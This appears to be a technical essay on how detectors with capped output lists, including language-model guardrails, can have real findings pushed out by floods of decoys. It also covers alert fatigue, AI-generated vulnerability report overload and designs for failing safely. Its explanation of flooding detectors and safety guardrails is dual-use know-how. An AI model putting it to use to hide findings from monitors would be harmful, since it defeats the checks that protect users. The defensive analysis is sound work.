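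Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, however. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five dangerous commands out of six. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. Perhaps many of them couldn't judge a command from a quick look, or assumed that the agent knew what it was doing. Fewer prompts would not fix either problem.

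Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That is plausible, though people may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work longer without interruption, so an independent replication would be valuable.

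### Floods used as a distraction

Evidence on alert fatigue shows that people respond worse when alerts are numerous, repetitive or rarely true, and a flood of decoys creates all three conditions. But nearly all of this evidence concerns unintentional false alarms, so it doesn't show how well a deliberate flood would work.

A deliberate flood could hide a real alert better than natural false alarms do, because an attacker can imitate the alerts a team has learned to dismiss and time the flood for a holiday weekend. It could also hide the alert less well, because natural false alarms build up over months, while a tenfold increase within an hour is conspicuous and may bring in the people the attacker hoped to avoid. An experiment could settle this by giving analysts the same real alert and adding decoys for some of them, chosen at random, but none of the studies above did so.

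Documented incidents leave room for doubt about what the attackers intended. On Christmas Eve 2012, thieves moved about $900,000 out of a California construction company's account at Bank of the West. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that a flood of traffic hit the bank's website shortly afterwards. A few months earlier, the FBI had warned banks that fraudsters were using such floods to distract staff from fraudulent transfers. The timing and the warning make it likely that the flood was a diversion, but both are circumstantial.

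Intent is even less clear in the 2011 theft of customer data from Sony's PlayStation Network. Sony told the US Congress that its security teams had been busy defending against denial-of-service attacks, which may have made the intrusion harder to detect. The company didn't know whether the people behind those attacks were working with the thieves or had helped them unintentionally. Sony also had a motive to stress the distraction, since it had to explain why it hadn't noticed the theft sooner.

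In both cases, the flood consisted of network traffic that kept staff busy. Neither shows decoy alerts displacing a real one in a list.

The iPhone fraud that Payer and Wüest describe is closer to that, because the flood filled the same inbox that received the purchase confirmation. The intent also seems clearer, since the flood and the fraud hit the same person at the same time. But email floods can also serve another purpose. Some criminals fill an employee's inbox, then call pretending to be technical support and offer to fix it. The flood gives them a pretext for the call, and they may not be trying to hide any message.

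### Honest overload: AI-found flaws in 2026

Open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely available software, have a similar problem even without an attacker. AI models now find security flaws much faster than people can check and fix them.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. By early 2026, the security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, roughly twenty times as many as the two or three a week it received about two years earlier. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

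Different people also began to report the same flaw. By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware explains that the list is private, so people can't see what others have already submitted. According to the new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day. The maintainers have to remove the duplicates by hand, while many detectors use software to do this.

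The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, received about ten new reports a day in late October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, rejects the advice to ignore them as AI "slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The reports are now typically accurate, though they run to hundreds of lines and often misjudge whether a bug is a security flaw. The maintainers' difficulty therefore comes mostly from a lack of time and little from distrust of the reports.

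Anthropic's own search for flaws shows where the work piles up. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes these figures for open-source software:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
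| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Each month, roughly 4,800 candidates arrived and 1,000 were reviewed, so the backlog grew by about 3,800. A real and serious flaw can wait unreviewed in that backlog even though nothing has deleted it.

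The security company VulnCheck judges the results much more harshly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of VulnCheck's count. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had reported 4,866 that weren't yet marked as fixed and hadn't yet reported 193.

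Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two totals for fixes differ because 217 counts entries with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is probably the better measure of repairs, and is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported.

The choice of measure matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and 2 November, while the number of candidates grew by 11,813. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) includes a September figure of 421 patched flaws from Anthropic's dashboard. By that measure, maintainers patched about 208 more in the same period, which is far more than 15 but still very few compared with the new candidates. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws,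 as Cornelißen points out, which may explain some of its sharp tone.

### When checking moves to the maintainers

Anthropic can reduce its own backlog by sending maintainers reports that nobody has checked. It does this for projects that ask for them, and in October it said it had sent almost 5,000. The dashboard gives a lower figure of 3,225, probably because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

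Unchecked reports shift the work to maintainers without reducing it. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were low-severity security flaws, and nine still awaited a decision. So six of the 25 he had decided on, or 24%, were security flaws.

This is far below the 94.2% that Anthropic reports as its share of true findings, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The curl sample is small and comes from one project that many people have already searched for flaws. Still, the share of findings that need a security fix is more useful to a maintainer deciding how much time to set aside.

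Ranking by severity should help people with limited time, but only if the ratings differ enough. Garrity compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If a maintainer with 100 reports starts with those that Claude rated high or critical, there are still about 91 to read. A tired person then has to choose among them, which is the same problem as tied scores in a capped list.

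Even so, curl's maintainers found a serious flaw in the flood of reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that they would release a new version a few weeks early because one of the 22 flaws was of high severity. The other 21 were less serious. The maintainers had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. This is a single success, and the maintainers could not have announced a flaw whose report they overlooked.

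### How maintainers limited their reporting channels

Some projects have responded by closing their reporting channels. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that curl would accept no reports of security flaws from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. In the terms used for software, this is an admission cap of zero. But people who had found a flaw knew that nobody would read their report during the closure, and they knew when they could submit it.

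The break gave the maintainers immediate relief and time for neglected work, according to Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. The maintainers had feared a wave of delayed reports. In the first week after reopening, they received seven, including one confirmed flaw of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The relief didn't last, because reports reached ten a day less than three months later.

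Since 1 October 2026, Google's reward program for open-source software has accepted no new reports of flaws in the products themselves. Google explained that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). In this case, reviewers have reason to distrust new reports as well as limited time to check them. The Internet Bug Bounty, another reward program, also paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). A closed program turns away valid reports along with invalid ones, although Google directs researchers to some of its other programs.

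Since 26 October, curl has instead divided its reports by severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) asks people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and to send only high and critical ones to the private channel. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity, so at ten reports a day, that could leave about one for the private channel. Stenberg doesn't expect the total work to shrink, but more people can share it, and reporters can see what others have already found.

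However, this division lets attackers read about the minor flaws before a fix is available. It also relies on honest ratings. Stenberg considers it unlikely that a researcher would understate a serious flaw, but someone who wanted to flood the private channel could overstate trivial ones. The maintainers would have to read enough of each report to see that it didn't belong there before redirecting it.

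They also limit proposed code changes, which have become more numerous with AI. Each contributor may have only two open at a time. Like a separate buffer for each process, this limit prevents one prolific contributor from crowding out the others, although a contributor could get around it by opening a second account.

Another approach is to check findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. That averages 16 or 17 reports per project, which a small team can realistically read. But a real flaw among the thousands reaches the maintainers only if the people and programs doing the checking recognise it.

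## What the cases share and how to report safely when a limit is reached

The table compares the seven cases. In its last column, "demonstrated" means that researchers made real evidence disappear in a test, "inferred" means that the loss follows from how the system works, and "possible" means that nobody has measured it.

| Case | Limit | What the system keeps | Overflow signal | Default at the limit | Displacement by decoys |
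|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 15 alerts per packet | Alerts from the highest-ranked rules | Counter in the statistics | Still blocks, but discards the alert | Inferred |
| Elastic | 100 alerts per rule run | The first 100 alerts it creates | Warning without a count | Skips events that the next run doesn't cover | Inferred |
| Falco and system auditing | Buffer space for events | Events that arrive while there is room | Alert with a count (Falco) | Loses events and continues | Demonstrated for Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit; inferred for Falco |
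| Google's scanner | About 3,000 findings per request | An arbitrary subset | Flag without a count | Returns the partial list | Inferred |
| Object detectors | 300 boxes per image | Boxes with the highest confidence | Usually none | Passes on the capped list | Possible |
| Language-model guardrails | Tokens in the answer | Whatever the model writes first | Stop reason | Returns the unfinished report | Inferred |
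| Human reviewers | Reading time | Whatever the reviewer opens | None | Leaves the rest unread | Possible |

Only the auditing case rests on an experiment in which researchers broke into a machine and then found no trace of the break-in in the log. The limit in that case is an admission cap, so the evidence for output caps is thinner, although the arithmetic often leaves little doubt that decoys can hide real findings.

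In all seven cases the limit works roughly as its designers intended. The harm comes later, when a person or program treats a partial report as complete. Raising the cap means a flood needs more decoys, but the recipient can still make the same mistake, so most of the designs below change what the report contains or what its recipient does with it.

One example illustrates most of them. A scanner checks files that customers upload, and its report can list at most 100 findings. One file contains 5,000 fake email addresses, followed by a stolen database key.

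### A verdict that doesn't depend on the list

The scanner can determine whether to block the file before it cuts the list. It only has to store the highest severity found so far, which is a single number regardless of how many decoys there are or what order they come in. If the company blocks files above a certain number of findings, the scanner can keep a running count in the same way.

This means the scanner has to read the whole file instead of stopping at the hundredth finding, so an attacker who can no longer hide the key may try to make the scan time out. The verdict therefore needs a third value, "unfinished", besides "block" and "allow", and the receiving program shouldn't treat an unfinished scan as a clean one. A redaction tool needs the position of every finding, so a correct verdict doesn't help it.

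NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has a similar requirement for filters between networks with different security rules. The software that coordinates the filters must ensure that they finish without errors, and NIST counts an unexpected stop as an error. A scanner that stops at its cap has stopped as designed, so the requirement may not cover it.

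### Overflow as a finding, and totals by type

If the scanner lists the overflow as a finding, the people who read the other findings will see it. Like the event proposed for Suricata, it needs a slot of its own. It should state the limit and the number of missing findings, and be rated as severe as the worst finding that could be missing. If the scanner ranks findings by severity and keeps the top ones, rather than an arbitrary subset, the last entry shows how severe a missing finding could be. For example, if the limit is 100 and the hundredth finding is of medium severity, nothing above medium is missing.

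An attacker can cause harmless overflows every day until people ignore the warnings. One warning per hour with a running total is less disruptive than one per file. The signal should also go only to the defender. Gu and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe where a cap lies, and an error message with an exact count would reveal it directly.

Totals by type are more informative than a single count. In the example, the report would show 5,000 email addresses and one database key, so the reader would know there is a key even if the list omits it. A program that receives the report can compare each total with the number of listed findings of that type, and any difference means that the list is incomplete. As with a single count, the scanner has to read the whole file to produce these totals.

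Totals help much less if the decoys look like the real finding. If there are 5,000 fake keys, a real one raises the total from 5,000 to 5,001, and nobody will notice. The types should also come from a fixed list. If the scanner made a separate type for every file name, for instance, an attacker could flood the totals as well.

### Grouping duplicates

If the 5,000 addresses are identical, the scanner can report them as one finding with a count, as long as it groups them before applying the cap. The reader loses some detail, such as the time and context of each copy.

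As with Elastic's alerts, an attacker can respond by varying the decoys. If the scanner then uses broader groups, a real finding may end up in the same line as the fakes. The scanner can reduce this risk by keeping a few examples from each group, including the one with the highest score. Redaction requires every position, so the scanner can group findings in the report a person reads but must still send the program the full list.

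### Slots reserved by type or source

The scanner can also reserve ten of its 100 slots for each of ten types of finding. The 5,000 addresses then fill only ten slots and can't crowd out the key, which belongs to a different type.

However, fixed shares make it easier to displace a finding with decoys of its own type. Ten fake keys ahead of the real one are enough, whereas a shared list would take 100 decoys. Fixed shares can also waste space, since a file containing only addresses gets a report with ten findings and 90 empty slots.

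Both problems shrink if part of the list stays open to every type, or if types can borrow slots that others don't need. The table assumes that the scanner keeps the first findings of each type, that all decoys come before the real finding, and that the file contains nothing else:

| Division of the 100 slots | Decoys of one other type needed to displace the finding | Decoys of the same type needed |
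|---|---|---|
| One shared list | 100 | 100 |
| Ten fixed slots per type | No number is enough | 10 |
| Five fixed slots per type, 50 shared | No number is enough | 55 |
| Ten slots per type, with unused slots lent to other types | No number is enough | 100 |

Lending is the best of these. An attacker could flood the other nine types to stop them from lending, but this takes 90 decoys, plus ten of the key's own type, so the total is still 100. The scanner can't determine which slots are free until it finishes, so it must store up to 100 findings of each type, or 1,000 in all, which is a small amount of memory for most programs.

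Giving each source a share of the limit, like auditing, helps when the decoys come from a different source than the real finding, but not when one person can pose as many sources. It can also discard genuine findings that cluster in one source, just as a limit per image region can discard real objects that are close together.

### Random sampling of the remainder

If the ranking is fixed, an attacker can predict which findings the cap will drop. The scanner can make this harder by filling 80 of its 100 slots by rank and the other 20 at random from the remaining findings.

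The gain is tiny for a single finding. If all 5,000 decoys outrank the key, 4,921 findings remain after the first 80, and the key has a 20 in 4,921 (0.4%) chance of being drawn. If the attack leaves 50 traces instead of one, the chance of drawing at least one is about 18%. Doubling the number of decoys would roughly halve these chances.

The sample is more useful for describing what the report leaves out. If all 20 sampled findings are fake addresses, most of the omitted findings probably are too. But at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 14% of them, nearly 700 findings, could still be something else, so the sample can't show that the file is safe.

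The scanner can draw a random sample from the remainder without storing all of it. It keeps the first 20 findings that miss the ranked slots. After that, the i-th such finding has a 20/i chance of replacing a randomly chosen one of the 20. This gives every finding in the remainder the same chance of being reported. The random numbers must be unpredictable, or an attacker could calculate which positions will be left out. Reserving 20 slots for the sample displaces the findings ranked 81st to 100th, which may be more useful on an ordinary day.

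### Why a predictable order is a weakness

People as well as programs have to choose what to inspect, and researchers have studied this choice as a game. Suppose an analyst can inspect one of two types of alert per shift, and an inspection always catches the attack. An undetected attack costs the company $6,000 if it triggers type A and $3,000 if it triggers type B. If the analyst always inspects A, the attacker triggers B and the company loses $3,000 every time.

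If the analyst instead inspects A in two shifts out of three, chosen at random, attack A goes unnoticed a third of the time and attack B two-thirds of the time. Either attack then costs the company $2,000 on average. Knowing these odds doesn't help the attacker, as long as they can't tell which type the analyst will inspect in a given shift.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled this problem in *Get Your Workload in Order* for staff with a fixed budget for auditing access to sensitive databases. In their model, would-be violators react to the auditing policy, and some give up when the risk of detection is too high.

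In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), Tong, Laszka and colleagues extended the game over many rounds and tested it with Suricata alerts. In each half-hour round, the attacker sees the number of waiting alerts of each type, what the defender inspected earlier and the odds the defender is using to choose alerts. The attacker then picks attacks within a budget, and the defender picks alerts to inspect. An attack succeeds if the defender inspects none of its alerts in that round.

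The researchers computed the defender's policy by training two programs against each other. In each round, one program learned the best attack against the defender's current mix of policies, and the other learned the best defence against the attacker's current mix. The researchers then added each new policy to the pool and recalculated the odds before the next round.

The network traffic came from a public dataset with only ten ordinary desktop computers, so Tong and colleagues multiplied the number of false alerts by 100. This gave about 91,800 per round, and the defender could inspect 1,000 of them in one of the main tests. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing the inspections evenly among the alert types. Inspecting alerts in the order of Suricata's fixed priorities did worst.

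Two of the seven alert types in the game had top priority, and they produced about 48,100 false alerts per round. A defender who inspected alerts in priority order spent all 1,000 inspections on them. Four of the seven attacks, including the port scan and the web attack, triggered no alerts of those two types, so they always succeeded. The attacker didn't need decoys, because ordinary false alerts already used up the inspections.

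The learned policy also adapts to the number of alerts waiting, so the 50% doesn't measure the effect of randomness alone. The policy does seem robust. It did only about 5% worse when the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, and in a second test with credit card fraud it typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%.

But randomising doesn't create more time to inspect alerts. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, studied an attacker who does send decoys. They based their simulation on a real security team that could inspect 1,920 alerts an hour and normally received 1,919. Over two weeks, the team could call in extra analysts to inspect another 28,800. It inspected alerts in order of arrival, so decoys could delay a real alert but not remove it. The team considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

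When the attacker could send as many decoys as the team had extra inspections, the wait stayed below two hours 97% of the time and never exceeded three hours. With 10% more decoys, the wait exceeded four hours 22% of the time. This larger flood added only about 5% to the normal number of alerts. A team running that close to capacity has very little protection against a flood, no matter how well it schedules its extra staff.

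Shah and colleagues also found an attack that took fewer resources. The defending team had to book extra analysts in blocks of 60 inspections, so an attacker who sent decoys in batches of 30 could make it waste part of each block. The extra staff ran out early, and the wait exceeded four hours 12% of the time. After the researchers retrained the defender's program on this attack, the wait stayed below two hours 95% of the time.

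Simple rules also did reasonably well. One was to call in help only when the backlog passed a set level, and then exactly enough to remove the excess. With equal budgets, the wait under this rule came closer to the four-hour limit than under the learned policy, but a manager can understand and check the rule.

### Continuing until the list is complete

A scanner can also return its findings in pages and let the receiving program request the next page until none are left. The example file has 5,001 findings, so at 100 per page the program would need 51 pages. No findings are dropped, so a redaction tool can mask them all.

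The pages must all come from the same finished scan. If the scanner searched the file again for each page and found things in a different order, a finding could be left out of every page. The last page also needs an explicit end marker, because an empty page might otherwise mean that the scanner had stopped before finishing.

Continuation lets a program fetch the rest of the list, so decoys delay real findings instead of pushing them out of the report. But an attacker can make the list so long that the program runs out of time, so it needs a maximum number of pages and a rule for what to do when it reaches that maximum. Continuation also doesn't help people, who won't read 51 pages.

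A program can also pass the whole input to a slower, more thorough detector instead of fetching the rest of the list. *Escalate or Close* (2026) examines this approach for web requests, using a fast model that settles the easy cases and escalates about 5% of ordinary traffic. If the slow stage can handle ten requests per second, it reaches capacity at about 200 ordinary requests per second.

It takes fewer harmless requests to fill the slow stage when they resemble attacks. The fast model called Clef escalated 8.2% of these requests, so 122 per second were enough. A simple model based on short character sequences escalated 33.5%, so 30 per second were enough. Padding reduced the number further for Clef, which escalated 97% of harmless requests with about 3,000 extra characters, so roughly ten per second filled the slow stage. The simple model escalated at most 5% of the padded requests.

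A defender could reject such long requests on arrival, but 7% of the distinct requests in the recorded traffic were just as long. Teams that rely on a second stage should therefore measure how many harmless but unusual inputs reach it.

### Failing closed, and what the standards ask for

If the list is still incomplete after these steps, the receiving program can refuse the input or hold it for review, so the stolen key can't get through behind decoys. This can also block or delay long inputs from honest people, and an attacker who can add decoys to someone else's file can get it blocked.

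Security standards have addressed for decades what a computer should do when it can no longer record what happens on it. The relevant safeguard in NIST's catalogue, AU-5, requires an organization to alert people it has named, within a period it has set, when audit logging fails. NIST counts a full log as a failure. Beyond the alert, the organization may choose to shut the system down, stop recording, overwrite the oldest records or take no further action.

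When a full log overwrites its oldest records, decoys must arrive after the real record to hide it, the reverse of the first-come rule. This may suit an intruder better, since they can attack first and then flood the log.

AU-5 also has five optional additions. They call for:

1. a warning when the log reaches a set percentage of its capacity;
2. an alert within seconds for failures that the organization considers urgent;
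3. rejecting or delaying network traffic when there is too much of it to log;
4. a full or partial shutdown, or a mode with fewer functions, unless another log is available;
5. a substitute log, which may record less than the main one.

According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, the capacity warning is part of the baseline for high-impact systems. NIST didn't list AU-5 among the changes in its August 2025 release. AU-5 doesn't cover detectors that cut their list of findings, but its basic rule of always telling someone and deciding in advance what else to do would suit them well.

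Linux Audit offers a similar choice. Its part in the kernel has three settings for critical errors such as an overflowing queue, which the Linux manual page *auditctl(8)* and the Linux manual page *audit_set_failure(3)* describe:

| Setting | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Skips the record and reports nothing |
| 1 (default) | Writes a message to the kernel's own log |
| 2 | Stops the whole machine |

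The manual suggests setting 2 for secure environments. This setting guarantees that nobody can keep using the machine while its records go missing. But Jiang and colleagues showed that a process without administrator rights can overflow this queue, so with setting 2 such a process could probably bring down the machine.

These settings apply only to the kernel (Grubb, 2013, *What constitutes -f failure?*). The audit daemon, a separate program that writes the records to disk and passes them to other programs, has its own settings. An administrator could choose the strictest kernel setting and still lose records silently in the daemon.

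man.cx's *auditd.conf* lists the daemon's possible responses when its internal queue overflows. It can do nothing, write a warning, restrict the machine to a single administrator or shut it down. It can also stop passing on events altogether, which is an odd response to losing one of them.

The same manual recommends responding to a filling disk in stages on systems where rules forbid any access without a record. The daemon first emails the administrator, then restricts the machine to its console, and finally shuts it down or keeps it restricted when no space is left. The early warning gives someone time to archive old logs and avoid a shutdown during an ordinary busy week, but a fast flood leaves less time.

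Tenable's *CIS Debian Linux 11 v1.0.0 L2 Server.audit* reproduces a security checklist for Debian servers that justifies the shutdown on the grounds that, in high-security settings, a record of unauthorised access matters more than availability. That may be right for a server that holds state secrets, but it would make little sense for an online shop.

### The price of a strict limit

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a strict limit harms honest users. In the system it studied, a small model on a device classifies images and sends those it is unsure about to a larger model in the cloud. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds per image and the large one takes 27.4. Normally, about 46% of images go to the cloud. Small changes to the images raised that share to 99.9%.

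The researchers then simulated 50 requests per second, half of them from attackers. If the cloud receives 46% of the honest requests and nearly all of the attackers' requests, it has to handle about 36.5 per second, which is about its capacity. The tail latency, the time within which 99% of the admitted honest requests finished, rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds without the attackers having to send any additional requests.

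The defence, Bounded Escalation, gives each source a token bucket, reserves part of the queue for logged-in users, and serves those users first. It doesn't try to recognise altered images. An optional global bucket limits all other users combined to about 15 cloud requests per second, with bursts of up to 20. If a request isn't admitted, the user receives the small model's answer.

The table shows the results for a flood that came from many identities. The latencies cover only honest requests that the cloud admitted.

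| Defence | Tail latency, logged-in users | Tail latency, all honest users | Honest requests rejected, users not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Bucket per source only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved capacity only | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global bucket | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
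| Bounded Escalation with the global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-source bucket hardly helped, because each identity stayed within its own limit. Against a more concentrated flood, it had cut latency for logged-in users to 252 milliseconds. Priority alone protected logged-in users about as well as the full defence did, but it made everyone else wait much longer than with no defence.

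Only the global bucket made the cloud fast for everyone it admitted, cutting tail latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also rejected 52.1% of honest requests from users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%. The latency figure excludes rejected requests, so it looks better than what most of these users would experience. Attackers still took up 59% of the cloud model's work, down from 68% without a defence. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%, because more of them received the small model's answer.

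For image classification, a slightly worse answer is an acceptable fallback. In a safety detector, the same fallback would fail open, because an attacker could fill the slow stage with decoys and then send a harmful input that only the fast model checks. The detector could hold rejected inputs instead, but then about half of the slow-stage requests from honest users who hadn't logged in would wait or fail. Logging in helps only if attackers can't easily get accounts, and the experiment didn't test floods from logged-in users.

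### Testing the whole chain

A team can test its own system by planting one serious finding and adding decoys until the report overflows. The test should run on a copy of the whole chain, including the program or person that receives the report, because an overflow signal can be lost before it reaches the recipient. Gu and colleagues also warn that a workload can stay within the limit of every stage and still overload the whole system.

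1. Choose a serious finding that the detector reliably reports when it is alone, such as a fake key in a known format. Run it without decoys and record the result.
2. Add harmless decoys in increasing numbers. For a cap of 100, suitable numbers are 99, 100, 200 and 1,000. If the limit isn't exact, as with Google's scanner, go well beyond it.
3. For each number, put the planted finding before, among and after the decoys. Do this once with decoys of the same type and severity, and once with different ones. Four numbers, three positions and two kinds of decoy make 24 runs.
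4. For each run, record the verdict, whether the planted finding is in the report, whether there is an overflow signal and where it appears, what the receiving program did, and how long everything took.
5. Repeat the runs if the detector may choose differently each time. A finding that survives once under an arbitrary rule may not survive the next time.

For a system that should block the planted finding, the records can be read as follows:

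| Planted finding in the report | Overflow signal | Receiving program | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Blocks the input | Nothing at this number of decoys |
| No | Yes | Blocks, splits or holds the input | Nothing, if the delay is acceptable |
| No | No | Blocks the input because of a separate verdict | The missing signal, since nobody can see why |
| No | Yes | Lets the input through | The receiving program |
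| No | No | Lets the input through | The detector, then the receiving program |

A redaction tool needs a stricter test, in which the team searches the finished document for the planted key and every decoy. If any of them is still legible, the tool worked from an incomplete list.

The team should also run a few weeks of ordinary inputs through the detector and count how many reach the cap, to estimate how much extra work failing closed would create. If a company scans 50,000 files a day and 0.2% of them overflow, it would have to hold 100 files a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person a little over eight hours, so the company would need to hire someone, raise the cap or split long files automatically before it started failing closed.
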